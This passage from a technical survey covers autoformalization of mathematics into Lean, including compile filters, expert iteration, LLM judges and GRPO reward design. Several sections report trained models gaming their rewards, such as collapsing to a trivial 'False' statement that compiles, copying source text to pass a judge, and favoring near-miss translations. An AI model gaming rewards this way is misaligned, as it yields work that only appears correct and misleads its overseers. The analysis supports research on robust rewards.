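| Llemma-7B, single output | 29.9% | 10.9% | 36% |
| Llemma-7B, filter and random choice | 88.6% | 21.2% | 24% |
| Llemma-7B, filter and Self-BLEU | 88.6% | 29.3% | 33% |

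Filtering raised accuracy a lot, but the share of compiling translations that were accurate (last column) fell for both models. The gain came from exercises where the single output had not compiled but one of the 50 samples did, and those exercises were probably harder than average. GPT-4o's compile rate rose by 27 percentage points and its accuracy by 14, so only about half of the improvement in compiling was an improvement in translation. Zhang and colleagues found a similar proportion in 2026 when they gave their agent access to Lean's feedback. Nearly half of the resulting gain in compilation came from translations that failed their test of meaning.

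In an ablation on the other half of the exercises, the researchers removed one part of the method at a time to measure how much each contributes. GPT-4o got 25.7% right with a random choice among all samples and 43.2% with a random choice among those that compiled. Using Self-BLEU to choose among the compiling samples added only 1.6 points. Llemma-34B, a larger sibling of Llemma-7B, got 9.3% with a random choice among all samples, 21.3% with a random choice among those that compiled, and 29.5% when Self-BLEU chose among those, so Self-BLEU helped it much more. GPT-4o's compiling candidates for a given exercise seem to have usually been all correct or all incorrect, which left Self-BLEU little to improve. Without the compilation filter, Self-BLEU did little for either model, and Llemma-34B did worse with it than with the single output.

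GPT-4o's accuracy on these exercises kept rising with more samples, from 25.7% with one to 34.4% with five, 38.8% with 20 and 44.8% with 50. Poiroux and colleagues also measured how often at least one candidate was correct, comparing candidates automatically with a reference translation instead of using human judges. With small open models, this share rose from 4.1% with one sample to 40.5% with 1,000. Their selection methods recovered only part of that gain, and they concluded that the main bottleneck was identifying a correct candidate rather than producing one.

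The group also tried voting on meaning rather than wording, by clustering candidates that Lean could prove equivalent and choosing from the largest cluster. This did no better than majority voting or Self-BLEU, and it took far more computation because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples.

The compile rate was a poor guide to which model translates best. With 50 samples, Llemma-34B had a compiling candidate for 89.6% of the exercises and GPT-4o for only 65.6%, yet GPT-4o was right far more often (44.8% against 29.5%). In the most extreme case, a test on 50 everyday mathematics questions, Llemma-7B had a compiling translation for every question after filtering, but only 8% were correct. These questions came without their answers, so a model had to solve each one before it could state the result, and compiling in Lean doesn't check whether the stated answer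 is right.

### Choosing among candidates that compile

Voting fails when a model makes the same mistake most of the time, or when the text has several readings and the most popular one is not what the writer meant. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) studies this problem for security rules at Amazon Web Services, where a program called a solver can decide which of two formulas implies the other. One example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A model might translate this as requiring an encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates. It might also require a signed token or an approved network address, or it might require only valid credentials of any kind. All of these translations are well-formed, but if the system enforces one that is too weak, insecure requests get through.

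Their method orders the candidates by logical strength, starting with the strongest ones that satisfy the rule and moving step by step to weaker ones. At each step, it uses a language model to check whether the extra cases allowed by the weaker formula still satisfy the rule, and the search stops when the answer is no. Only a mistaken "yes" can let a violation through, since a mistaken "no" leaves the formula stricter than necessary.

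In 20 cases that experts judged, this method never chose a formula that was too weak. A majority vote over clusters of equivalent formulas chose one in 25% of cases, and Universal Self-Consistency, in which a language model picks the candidate most consistent with the others, chose one in 10%. The ordering matters as much as the extra questions. When the same language model judged each candidate as a whole, without the ordering, the choice was too weak in 25% of cases, and in another 30% the model rejected every candidate. Among 152 further rules, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three cases in which the method chose a formula that was too weak, but they checked by hand only the cases that an automatic judge had flagged.

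It is not obvious how to carry this over to mathematics. No solver can decide in general which of two Lean statements implies the other. A bias toward stronger formulas also causes a different problem there, because a statement that is too strong may be false and therefore unprovable.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a system that turns a program's documentation into formal claims about the program's behavior. After a syntax check, the system runs the program on many generated inputs to see whether each claim holds. A correctly translated claim can fail because the program has a bug, so the system keeps failed claims as candidates too. It scores how well each candidate covers the original sentence, then returns the best one that passed and the best one that failed. Similarly, when the formal version of a published theorem turns out to be false,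 the error may be in the translation or in the theorem itself.

Other systems apply the compile filter to something besides the translation. *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (2026) uses it to choose among proposed answers to a mathematics problem. The system writes one formal statement for each answer and selects the highest-ranked answer whose statement compiles. This can reject an answer of the wrong type, such as a set where the problem asks for a number, but it can't distinguish 7 from 8, since both give well-typed statements. The paper therefore does not guarantee that the selected answer is correct.

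To formalize research papers, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, select among candidate definitions rather than whole theorems. Several agents each formalize the same concept missing from Mathlib, along with some well-known facts about it. The system ranks the attempts by the share of those facts it proved, a language model's opinion on whether the definition is faithful, and code length. If no attempt is good enough, it starts more agents. Attempts must still compile, but the ranking depends on evidence that compiling the definition alone does not provide.

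### Expert iteration

The same filter can produce training data. In expert iteration, a model generates many outputs, and developers retrain it on the ones that pass an automatic check. The cycle then repeats with the retrained model.

In an early example, *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that a large language model could translate 25.3% of mathematical competition problems perfectly into Isabelle. They then used machine-translated statements to improve an existing neural prover, a program that searches for proofs. The prover attempted the translated theorems, Isabelle checked its attempts, and the successful proofs became training material for the next version. The proof rate on MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition-level problems, rose from 29.6% to 35.2%, the best result at the time.

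Training on the translations helped, even if only about a quarter of them are perfect. The model in training was a prover, and it can learn from a checked proof even when the statement doesn't match the competition problem. Most wrong statements are therefore still usable exercises, although mistranslations do some harm. A statement with contradictory hypotheses, for example, teaches the prover to look for contradictions.

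It is different when the model in training is the translator. Let $q_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model translates text $x$ as $y$, with $V(y)$ again standing for the compiler's verdict. Suppose the model produces at least some compiling translations of $x$, and retraining makes it reproduce the filtered data exactly. Its new probabilities are then

$$q_1(y \mid x) = \frac{q_0(y \mid x)\,V(y)}{\sum_{y'} q_0(y' \mid x)\,V(y')}.$$

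Everything the new model writes for $x$ compiles, so another round of filtering removes nothing and $q_2 = q_1$. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the share of faithful outputs would stay at 67%. A prover can keep improving after the first round, because each new version may prove theorems that the previous one could not.

Real retraining is never this exact. A translator that has learned Mathlib's vocabulary from easy texts may start to produce compiling translations of harder ones, and further rounds can then help. But the filter rewards translations only for being well-typed, not for being faithful. It can even favor translations that leave out a condition, because they also leave out the Mathlib names needed to express it and so have fewer ways to fail to compile.

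### Compiling the statement and the proof together

Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tried to get more feedback from the compiler than it gives on a statement alone. Their model must translate both a statement and its proof from English, so that Lean can check the two together. The aim is still to translate the statement well, and the proof is included to test that translation.

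The inequality of means from the first section shows how this can work. Suppose a model forgets that $u$ and $v$ must not be negative:

```lean
theorem mean_ineq_bad (u v : ℝ) :
    Real.sqrt (u * v) ≤ (u + v) / 2 := by
  rw [Real.sqrt_mul hu v]
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (Real.sqrt u - Real.sqrt v),
    Real.sq_sqrt hu, Real.sq_sqrt hv]
```

This statement compiles with `sorry` as its proof, although it is false for $u = v = -1$. With the translated proof, Lean stops at the first step because it can't find `hu`, the assumption that $u$ is not negative. The error shows that the statement omits an assumption the English proof used.

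Compiling the statement and proof together is a stricter filter than compiling the statement alone, but it can still reject a faithful statement because of an unrelated error in the proof, such as a misspelled lemma name. It can also accept an unfaithful statement if that statement is provable and the model adapts the proof to it, as it could for the version restricted to numbers of at least 1.

### The FormL4 dataset

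To train such a model, Lu and colleagues built a dataset called FormL4. They extracted theorems and their proofs from Mathlib and had Gemini-Pro-1.5, a Google model, translate them into English. This is the reverse of autoformalization, and language models are generally better at it. They instructed Gemini to translate the statement, explain each formal step, and then write a proof that does not name any Lean function. Without the explanation step, models tended to describe the Lean code line by line, which would have revealed the code the trained model was supposed to produce.

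| Part of FormL4 | Items | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 14,250 | Mathlib theorems with proofs, translated into English |
| Random test | 950 | Further theorems from the same pool |
| Basic test | 970 | Theorems from Mathlib files on fundamental concepts |
| Real test | 967 | Everyday mathematics questions with answers, and no Lean version |

For the real test, the researchers turned each question into a claim by adding its answer and a request to prove it. They didn't need a reference formalization in Lean because they scored the output mainly by whether it compiled.

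Four Lean experts checked 60 of the English translations of statements and judged 72% of them successful. The rate was 87.5% for the basic test and 57.5% for the random test. The Lean half of every training pair comes from Mathlib and is sound, but in many pairs the English half apparently has a different meaning. The compiler can't detect these mismatches, and a model trained on them learns to mistranslate.

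### A verifier trained on compiler errors

When Lean reports an error, it also reports where the error is. Lu and colleagues used the location of the first error to label the individual steps of an output, counting the steps before it as correct and everything from it onward as incorrect. They trained a second model on these labels, which they call a process-supervised verifier. Given the English text and the formal steps so far, the verifier estimates the probability that the latest step is correct.

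Write the labels as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and let $p_t$ be the probability that the verifier gives to the actual label of step $t$. This is its estimate that the step is correct if the label is 1, and one minus that estimate if the label is 0. The loss for an output of $m$ steps is

$$\ell = -\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_m}{m},$$

and training minimizes the average loss over all outputs.

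For comparison, the researchers trained an outcome-supervised verifier, which uses the same formula but gives every step of an output the same label, 1 if the whole output compiles and 0 if not. If an output has four steps and its first error is at the third, the process labels are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the outcome labels are 0, 0, 0, 0. A verifier that assigns the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 has a loss of about 0.23 under the process labels. Its loss under the outcome labels is about 1.12, because it assigns high probabilities to the first two steps, which Lean accepted but which are labeled 0.

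Lean sometimes reports an error in a different place from the mistake that caused it. In `mean_ineq_bad`, the mistake is in the statement, but Lean reports the error in the first step of the proof. If the statement counts as a separate step, it gets the label "correct" because it comes before the reported error.

The verifier and the translator then take turns improving each other:

1. The verifier scores the translator's outputs by how likely they are to compile, and the researchers retrain the translator on the ones it approves.
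2. The improved translator produces new outputs for the training texts, and Lean compiles them and reports the errors.
3. The researchers retrain the verifier on these outputs, which contain more successes than before, with the new step labels.

Lu and colleagues give speed as one reason to predict Lean's compilation result with a model, even though running Lean gives an exact answer. Compiling 1,000 examples took about ten minutes on their setup, while generating them took one or two.

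### What the cycle improved

The researchers started from Mistral-7B, a small open model, and measured how often the statement and proof compiled together on the first try:

| Model | Random test | Basic test | Real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no special training | 1.38% | 1.53% | 5.85% |
| Mistral trained on FormL4 (baseline) | 21.89% | 28.76% | 23.72% |
| Baseline plus compiler-filtered data | 26.21% | 34.12% | 26.14% |
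| Baseline plus verifier-filtered data | 25.87% | 33.95% | 25.91% |
| Baseline plus both | 27.43% | 35.67% | 26.87% |

The verifier selected training data almost as well as Lean did, and using both worked slightly better than using either alone. On the real test the benefit is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the combined model 23.72%, the same score as the baseline. Labels for each step helped only a little; after the second round of training, the process-supervised verifier beat the outcome-supervised one by about two points at picking a candidate that compiles.

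A much larger gain came before the cycle began. A model trained on FormL4 alone scored 5.34% on the real test. To make the baseline, the researchers had this model translate two sets of ordinary mathematics questions, one grade-school and one competition, ten times each, and trained it further on the outputs that compiled. This round of expert iteration accounts for most of the rise to 23.72%. The model's outputs compiled for 8.16% of the grade-school problems and only 0.65% of the competition problems, so the compile filter would have kept mostly easy material.

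These figures are all compile rates. To measure faithfulness, Lu and colleagues had Lean experts rate 60 translated statements that all compiled on their own. For half of them, the proof also compiled. Those statements scored 0.75 on average, where 1 means that all raters found the translation successful, while the statements whose proofs failed scored 0.50. The difference is statistically significant, so a compiling proof is evidence that the statement is faithful. But a quarter of the statements with compiling proofs were wrong, and requiring a complete proof would have discarded about 15 of the roughly 37 faithful statements in the sample.

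There is little evidence that the cycle itself made translations more faithful. The experts gave the baseline 0.78 and the improved model 0.80, a difference that is not statistically significant. These two scores also don't fit the average of 0.62 for all 60 statements, which should lie between them if each statement came from one of the two models. The scores were 0.85 on the basic test, 0.73 on the random test and 0.30 on the real test, which the researchers had expected to be one of the easier ones.

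Lu and colleagues write that Lean can confirm the formal proof but not "its semantic correspondence to the original natural language", and that human experts judge this better even when the compiler has proof steps to check. They suggest that their verifier may help because, unlike Lean, it takes the English text as input, and they cite the combined model's better compile rates in support. These rates are weak evidence, because the verifier was trained on labels that depend only on the formal text. A faithful translation and an unfaithful one that both compile received the same labels. The verifier could still have learned something about meaning, but a higher compile rate is not evidence that it did. Lu's later work, FormalAlign, trained for meaning directly, and *FormalRx* describes it as a scorer that learns to tell whether an informal and a formal statement match.

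### Adding a judge to the filter

Most later pipelines keep the compile filter, then use a language model to judge whether the translations that compile preserve the original meaning. In the example with 1,000 outputs, suppose the judge accepts 90% of the 200 faithful translations and 20% of the 100 wrong ones. That leaves 180 faithful translations and 20 wrong ones, so the faithful share rises from 67% to 90%, but the judge discards 20 faithful translations. Unlike the compile filter, a judge can reject faithful translations as well as accept wrong ones.

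*Goedel-Prover* (2025) uses such a judge to prepare statements for training a prover by expert iteration. The judge compares each Lean statement with its source on four points, including whether every assumption and goal is present, and returns "Appropriate" or "Inappropriate".

*MathForm* (2026) applies the same idea to training data for a translator. An initial check discards any output that contains proof steps or other material beyond the statement. Lean compiles the rest, and a language model then looks for errors such as missing assumptions or quantifiers in the wrong order. A translation that fails goes back to the generator with the reasons. After three unsuccessful rounds, the system drops the sample.

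*AuXSpec* (2026) shows how much such a filter can discard. It trains a model to write formal specifications of programs through three rounds of expert iteration. The model works on each problem in a chain of attempts, with up to eight repairs, or 16 in the final round of training. Both the compiler and a judge must accept the result. Of 12,225 chains, 4,960 (about 41%) succeeded, and they yielded most of the 6,652 training examples. The paper notes that this process added more examples of repairs than of successful first attempts.

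Some errors survive both compilation and a language model's review. *FormalEvolve* (2026) searches for many different formalizations of the same statement, archives those that compile, and uses a language model to judge their meaning. Because that judge can be wrong, the researchers audited outputs by hand, 50 from their method and 50 from each of two simpler ones. In each group, 42 or 43 were faithful, three to five were partly faithful, and three or four had severe errors.

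## Reinforcement learning with a compile reward

Expert iteration trains a model only on its successful outputs, while reinforcement learning also uses the failures. The model writes several outputs, a program gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. This cycle repeats with the updated model hundreds of times or more. Lean can supply part of the reward, but the training also reinforces ways of earning the reward that have little to do with translation.

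### Group relative policy optimization

Most of the work on autoformalization uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For one source text $x$, the model samples a group of $G$ translations, often eight, and each translation $y_i$ receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes an advantage for each translation by comparing its reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

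A translation with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. Here is an invented group of four translations of the inequality of means, scored first by compilation alone and then by a reward that also requires a language model to accept the meaning:

| Translation | Compile reward | Advantage | Reward with judge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
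| Faithful | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Misspells a Mathlib name | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Lacks a bracket | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Omits $u, v \ge 0$, so it is false | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the compile reward, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so training reinforces the false statement as much as the faithful one. With the judge, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, and training reinforces only the faithful translation.

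The update itself limits how far the model can move at once. Let $\rho_i$ be the new probability of $y_i$ divided by its old probability. Training increases the average over the group of

$$\min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\bigr),$$

where "clip" replaces a value outside the given range by the nearest end of the range. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, raising the probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit in that update. In practice the calculation runs over tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, and every token of a translation shares its advantage.

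When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect, so texts that are too easy or too hard waste computation. *MathForm* drops groups with equal rewards during training. Its 3,000 training texts are problems that its data pipeline had failed to formalize but that its model could sometimes get right.

### Collapse under a compile-only reward

The compile reward $V(y)$ does not depend on the source text, so a model can get the maximum reward by writing the same well-formed statement every time. Suppose honest attempts at translation compile 60% of the time, a trivial statement always compiles, and the model currently produces each kind half the time. The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. In a large group, an honest attempt has an average advantage of $(0.6 - 0.8)/0.4 = -0.5$, and the trivial statement has an advantage of $+0.5$.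 The trivial statement becomes more common, and its average advantage stays higher at every later step. Once the model writes nothing else, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so the compile reward can no longer make the model return to honest attempts.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, observed this collapse when they removed the check on meaning from their reward. One of their test problems asks for a proof that a holomorphic function on an open set is constant if its imaginary part is constant. (Holomorphic means differentiable in the complex sense.) The model's translation was this:

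```lean
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

In Lean, `False` is the statement that never holds. A theorem stating it still compiles if the proof is `sorry`, so a compile reward doesn't even favor true statements. Only the theorem's name relates to the source, and it refers to the real part instead of the imaginary one. On the test set, 100% of this model's outputs compiled, and the judge accepted none of them.

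Removing the compiler instead of the judge also ruined the training. The model learned to copy sentences from the problem into its answer. The judge accepted these answers as consistent 75% of the time, but only 0.27% of the outputs compiled.

A compile-only reward can also do harm without causing such a complete collapse. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded a model whenever its repair of an ordinary program compiled. The compile rate rose quickly and then fell back, while the share of repairs that compiled and behaved correctly stayed flat or fell slightly.

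*Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization* (Sorg, 2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, also reports that rewarding compile success alone produces well-formed but empty statements. Sorg combines the compile reward with one of two measures of meaning. If a reference formalization exists, the reward can use BEq, which counts two formal statements as equivalent when the checker verifies a proof of each from the other. If none exists, the reward uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. This gives a continuous score and needs no paired data.

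Sorg's best model raised the compile rate on RLMEval, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, from 17.3% to 26.0% with one attempt and from 76.4% to 85.5% with 50. The gains in BEq were only "modest", so the model seems to have learned mostly how to write statements that compile. Sorg also stresses the importance of a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. This discourages the model from collapsing onto one statement. Huang and colleagues trained without the penalty and relied on the judge to prevent collapse.

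### Multiplying the compiler's verdict by a judge's

The reward in *FormaRL* is 1 if a translation compiles and a language model finds it consistent with the source, and 0 otherwise:

$$r(x, y) = V(y)\,J(x, y),$$

where $J(x, y)$ is 1 if the judge accepts and 0 if it doesn't. A trivial statement now earns nothing unless it gets past the judge.

Huang and colleagues trained several small models, including Alibaba's programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on only 859 problem texts from MiniF2F and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. They used no formal translations of these problems. For comparison, they also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with ordinary supervised learning on 25,200 pairs of informal and formal statements. The main test used 1,000 problems from undergraduate textbooks that none of the training sets drew on. DeepSeek-V3, a large model, judged outputs during training, and the much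 smaller Qwen2.5-7B judged the test outputs. The last row of the table shows an additional run that used Qwen2.5-7B as the judge in training too.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Compiles, 1 attempt | Accepted, 1 attempt | Compiles, 16 attempts | Accepted, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 2.4% | – | – |
| Supervised, 25,200 pairs | 20.4% | 7.5% | 63.6% | 21.2% |
| GRPO, DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 18.6% | 9.6% | 66.7% | 33.6% |
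| GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 28.5% | 11.7% | 79.8% | 31.3% |

With 16 attempts, only the first translation that compiled went to the judge, so the extra attempts did not give the judge more chances to make a mistake. The model trained with DeepSeek-V3 compiled slightly less often on the first attempt than the supervised model, but the judge accepted about half of its compiling translations, compared with 37% of the supervised model's. Here the composite reward appears to have improved the meaning of the translations, not only their form.

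The method also improved RAutoformalizer, a specialist model trained earlier on 243,000 pairs. It went from 6.2% to 11.9% on the textbook problems with one attempt. On ProofNet it went from 19.7% to 46.9%, but ProofNet's texts were among the 859 used for training, so this larger gain is weaker evidence of improvement on new problems.

Passing both checks is still a demanding target. To illustrate the composite reward, the paper prints a translation of the same problem about holomorphic functions, and it isn't faithful either. Its two hypotheses, slightly simplified, are these:

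```lean
(hol : ∀ U : Set ℂ, IsOpen U ∧ ∀ w ∈ U, ∃ L : ℂ,
    ∀ a b, a ∈ U ∧ b ∈ U → f a - f b = L * (a - b))
(im_const : ∀ z w, f z = f w → (f z).im = (f w).im)
```

The first hypothesis should require `f` to be holomorphic. Because of the "and" sign after `IsOpen U`, it instead requires every set of complex numbers to be open, which is false for a single point, so the theorem is vacuous. The second should require the imaginary part to be constant, but it requires only that equal values have equal imaginary parts, which is true of every function. The translation is a much more dangerous output than `False` because it has the right vocabulary and layout.

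### Adding the two verdicts, and rewarding proofs

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Mathesis*, add the two verdicts instead of multiplying them:

$$r(x, y) = V(y) + J(x, y).$$

With the sum, a translation can earn 0, 1 or 2. This helps early in training, because a translation that meets one of the two conditions still earns more than one that meets neither. On hard texts, however, the sum can reinforce unfaithful translations. Suppose that two translations in a group of four compile, but none of the four is acceptable in meaning. The product gives all four a reward of 0, so the group has no effect on training. The sum gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, as a compile-only reward would, so the two unfaithful translations that compile get an advantage of $+1$.

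Changing the relative weight of the two reward terms can change how translations rank within a GRPO group. A translation that only compiles and one that only satisfies the judge tie under the plain sum, but doubling either weight would put one ahead of the other. Yu and colleagues argue that the relative weight hardly matters because GRPO compares rewards only within a group, but this reasoning holds only for multiplying the whole reward by a constant.

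Training started from Kimina-Autoformalizer, a 7-billion-parameter model already specialized in autoformalization, and used about 32,000 problems. The researchers selected most of these by sampling 14 translations of each candidate problem and keeping the problem only if the translations did not all receive the same reward.

A second stage of training used proofs. The model wrote several translations of each problem, and the researchers ran a prover on those that passed both checks. They then trained the model to prefer translations that the prover proved over those it did not, using direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. This favors faithful statements over false ones, but it also favors statements that are easy to prove for the wrong reason. Yu and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks for a proof that a certain sequence is arithmetic,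 where a faulty translation lists that conclusion among the hypotheses. A prover would succeed at once, so only the judge can prevent this translation from being rewarded.

Gaokao-Formal is a set of 495 proof problems from China's college entrance exam, which the group built for this work. An LLM-based scorer called LeanScorer assessed the meaning of translations that compiled. With one attempt per problem, the results were these:

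| Model | Compiles | Compiles and accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 50% | 21% |
| Mathesis after GRPO | 88% | 45% |
| Mathesis after both stages | 93% | 50% |

Other groups found a much smaller improvement. Su, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization*, ran both models on the same benchmark, and about 84% of each model's translations compiled. Their judge accepted 44.6% of Kimina's translations and 49.8% of Mathesis's, a gain of 5 points instead of 29. *MathForm* compared the two on six other benchmarks with eight attempts per problem, and the average acceptance rate was 34.4% for Kimina and 35.0% for Mathesis. Differences in the prompts, sampling settings, Lean version or judge could explain why these gains are smaller than the original one. In any case, the starting model's low compile rate in the original comparison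 explains much of the reported gain.

### Rewarding self-criticism

The systems so far give the reward once, at the end of an output. *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a formal statement, criticize it in words and rewrite it, repeating until the model finds no fault in the statement. The model does this in one continuous output, without calling Lean.

If only the final statement earned a reward, the critiques would be unsupervised and could turn into empty phrases. The researchers therefore use two kinds of reward. The final statement earns 1 if it compiles and a judge finds it consistent with the source, as in *FormaRL*. Each critique also earns 1 if a second, larger judge considers it accurate. A critique earns nothing if it approves a faulty statement or finds fault with a correct one.

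Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$, with the final statement as the last step. Each step is credited with part of what comes after it:

$$G_t = \operatorname{clip}(r_t + \gamma\, G_{t+1},\ r_{\min},\ r_{\max}),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1 and $G$ after the last step is 0. Take $\gamma = 0.9$, bounds of 0 and 1, an accurate first critique, an inaccurate second one and a correct final statement. Working backward, the final statement gets 1, the second critique and the statement it refers to get 0.9, and the first step gets $1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 1.81$, which the upper bound reduces to 1. GRPO then compares these values across all the steps of all the outputs in the group, so different parts of one output can have different advantages.

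The upper bound matters because it is easy to add more critiques. Without it, an output with ten accurate critiques and a wrong final statement would start with a value of about 6.5, while one with a single accurate critique and a correct final statement would start with 1.9.

Chen and colleagues built the model on Qwen3 in versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters, training it first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. They tested what each part of the smaller model contributes. The scores are the percentages of statements that compile and pass a language model's check on meaning:

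| Version | MiniF2F | ProofNet | Putnam | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 87.7 | 65.6 | 57.3 | 46.7 |
| No reward for critiques | 87.7 | 65.6 | 52.1 | 40.0 |
| No bounds on $G_t$ | 84.0 | 59.6 | 48.9 | 26.7 |
| No reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 62.3 | 49.4 | 30.0 |
| No critiques at all | 82.7 | 59.1 | 40.8 | 16.7 |

Reinforcement learning without the bounds was worse on all four benchmarks than no reinforcement learning. Rewarding the critiques made no difference on the first two benchmarks and helped on the other two, both from competitions. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 6.7-point gain there amounts to two problems. Much of the benefit comes from the format itself, since the model that writes critiques but has had no reinforcement learning already beats the version that translates in one pass. During reinforcement learning, the average output grew from 2,300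 to 4,800 tokens, although the reward has no length term.

### A reward without the compiler

Shebzukhov (2026), in *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, a Stanford course project, leaves Lean out of the reward altogether. One model, $f$, translates a statement $s$ into Lean, and a second model, $g$, translates the result back into English. The reward is the similarity between the original and the version that comes back:

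$$r(s) = \cos\bigl(e(s),\ e(g(f(s)))\bigr),$$

where $e$ is an embedding and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. GRPO trains $f$, and $g$ stays fixed. The base model, Qwen3.5-2B, is small. Shebzukhov first trained it on about 75,000 pairs and then ran GRPO on 7,700 further texts with eight samples each.

The average similarity rose from 0.513 to 0.669 on new problems from the same collection, and from 0.422 to 0.561 on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. But the test used the same back-translator and embedding as the reward, so the gain may partly come from learning to suit those two models. Such embeddings can also give nearly the same score to two sentences that differ only in a word such as "positive", the word missing from Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

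Shebzukhov also found that when the supposed Lean code resembled English, the back-translator sometimes repeated the original sentence word for word, and the output earned a perfect score. Huang and colleagues saw something similar when they removed the compiler from their reward. Shebzukhov names compiler feedback as the most important next step.

### When a near-miss earns more than an honest attempt

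A composite reward prevents the collapse to `False`, but it can still favor the wrong translation. Suppose that an honest attempt at a difficult text compiles with probability 0.6, and that the judge accepts it with probability 0.9 if it compiles. Its expected reward is $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$. A near-miss leaves out the hypothesis hardest to express in Lean. It compiles with probability 0.95, and the judge overlooks the omission with probability 0.6, so its expected reward is $0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.57$ and GRPO will reinforce it over the honest attempt.

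Near-misses have a small lead in reward, but they have it in every update. If the model starts with equal shares of honest attempts and near-misses and ends with only near-misses, the average reward rises from 0.555 to 0.57 and the compile rate from 77.5% to 95%. Assuming that honest attempts are faithful whenever they compile, the share of faithful outputs meanwhile falls from 30% to zero. One warning sign is that the share of compiling translations the judge accepts falls from 72% to 60%.

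The near-miss earns more reward on average when its compile rate times its acceptance rate exceeds that of the honest attempt. In this example, the judge would have to catch at least 43% of the near-misses to prevent that. If honest attempts compiled only 20% of the time, as they might in an area that Mathlib barely covers, the judge would have to catch about 81%. A judge that catches enough near-misses in school algebra can therefore catch too few in advanced mathematics.

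The two GRPO runs in the table for *FormaRL* fit this pattern. With the weaker judge in training, the first-attempt compile rate rose from 18.6% to 28.5%, but the share of compiling translations that the judge accepted fell from 52% to 41%. The same weak model judged the test, so the true decline may be larger. Huang and colleagues also observe that models trained with weaker judges tend to produce translations that compile more often but preserve the meaning less.

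Partial credit can reward a translation that changes the theorem. Su and colleagues give 0 to translations that don't compile and otherwise use a score between 0 and 1 from a language model, Google's Gemini Flash 3, which compares the output with a reference translation. In one of their examples, $S$ is a set of rational numbers closed under addition and multiplication. For every rational $r$, exactly one of three things holds: $r$ is in $S$, $-r$ is in $S$, or $r = 0$. The task is to show that $S$ is the set of positive rationals. Gemini gave 0.5 to the model's translation, which requires only that at least one of the three hold and so makes the theorem false, since the set of all rationals also qualifies.

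GRPO can cancel the effect of this seemingly reasonable grade because it divides by the spread of the group's rewards. If the other three translations in a group of four fail to compile, the rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the false statement has an advantage of 1.73, the same as a perfect translation would have received in its place. Half credit means half the reinforcement only when the group contains better translations.

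Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 pairs and then applied GRPO to about 16,000 texts. If a problem asked for a value, they added the answer to the text, so the model only had to translate. On Gaokao-Formal, GRPO raised the compile rate from 61.8% to 77.6% and the share the judge accepted from 41.0% to 51.4%, so the compile–faithfulness gap grew from 20.8 to 26.2 points. On Putnam problems the gap grew from 14.2 to 24.3 points. Among translations that compiled, the share the judge accepted stayed near 66% on Gaokao-Formal and 50% on the Putnam problems, so nearly all the gain in accepted translations came with the gain in compiling. That isn't necessarily a sign of drift, since the newly compiling translations probably belong to harder problems.

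These gains required new texts, since GRPO improved almost nothing when all its texts came from the 20,000 pairs of the first stage. In another run, which skipped the supervised stage, the judge accepted only 55% of the Gaokao-Formal translations that compiled. Su and colleagues suggest that the compile requirement, which comes first in the reward, may have made training favor form over meaning.

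Reinforcement learning does not always widen the gap between the compile rate and the accepted share. *MathForm* multiplies the compiler's and the judge's verdicts, as *FormaRL* does, and removes texts that allow several reasonable formalizations. With eight attempts per problem, its reinforcement learning raised the average compile rate over six benchmarks from 84.4% to 88.1% and the accepted share from 66.5% to 72.4%. The judge in the test was a larger model from the same family as the judge in the reward, so the two may miss some of the same errors.

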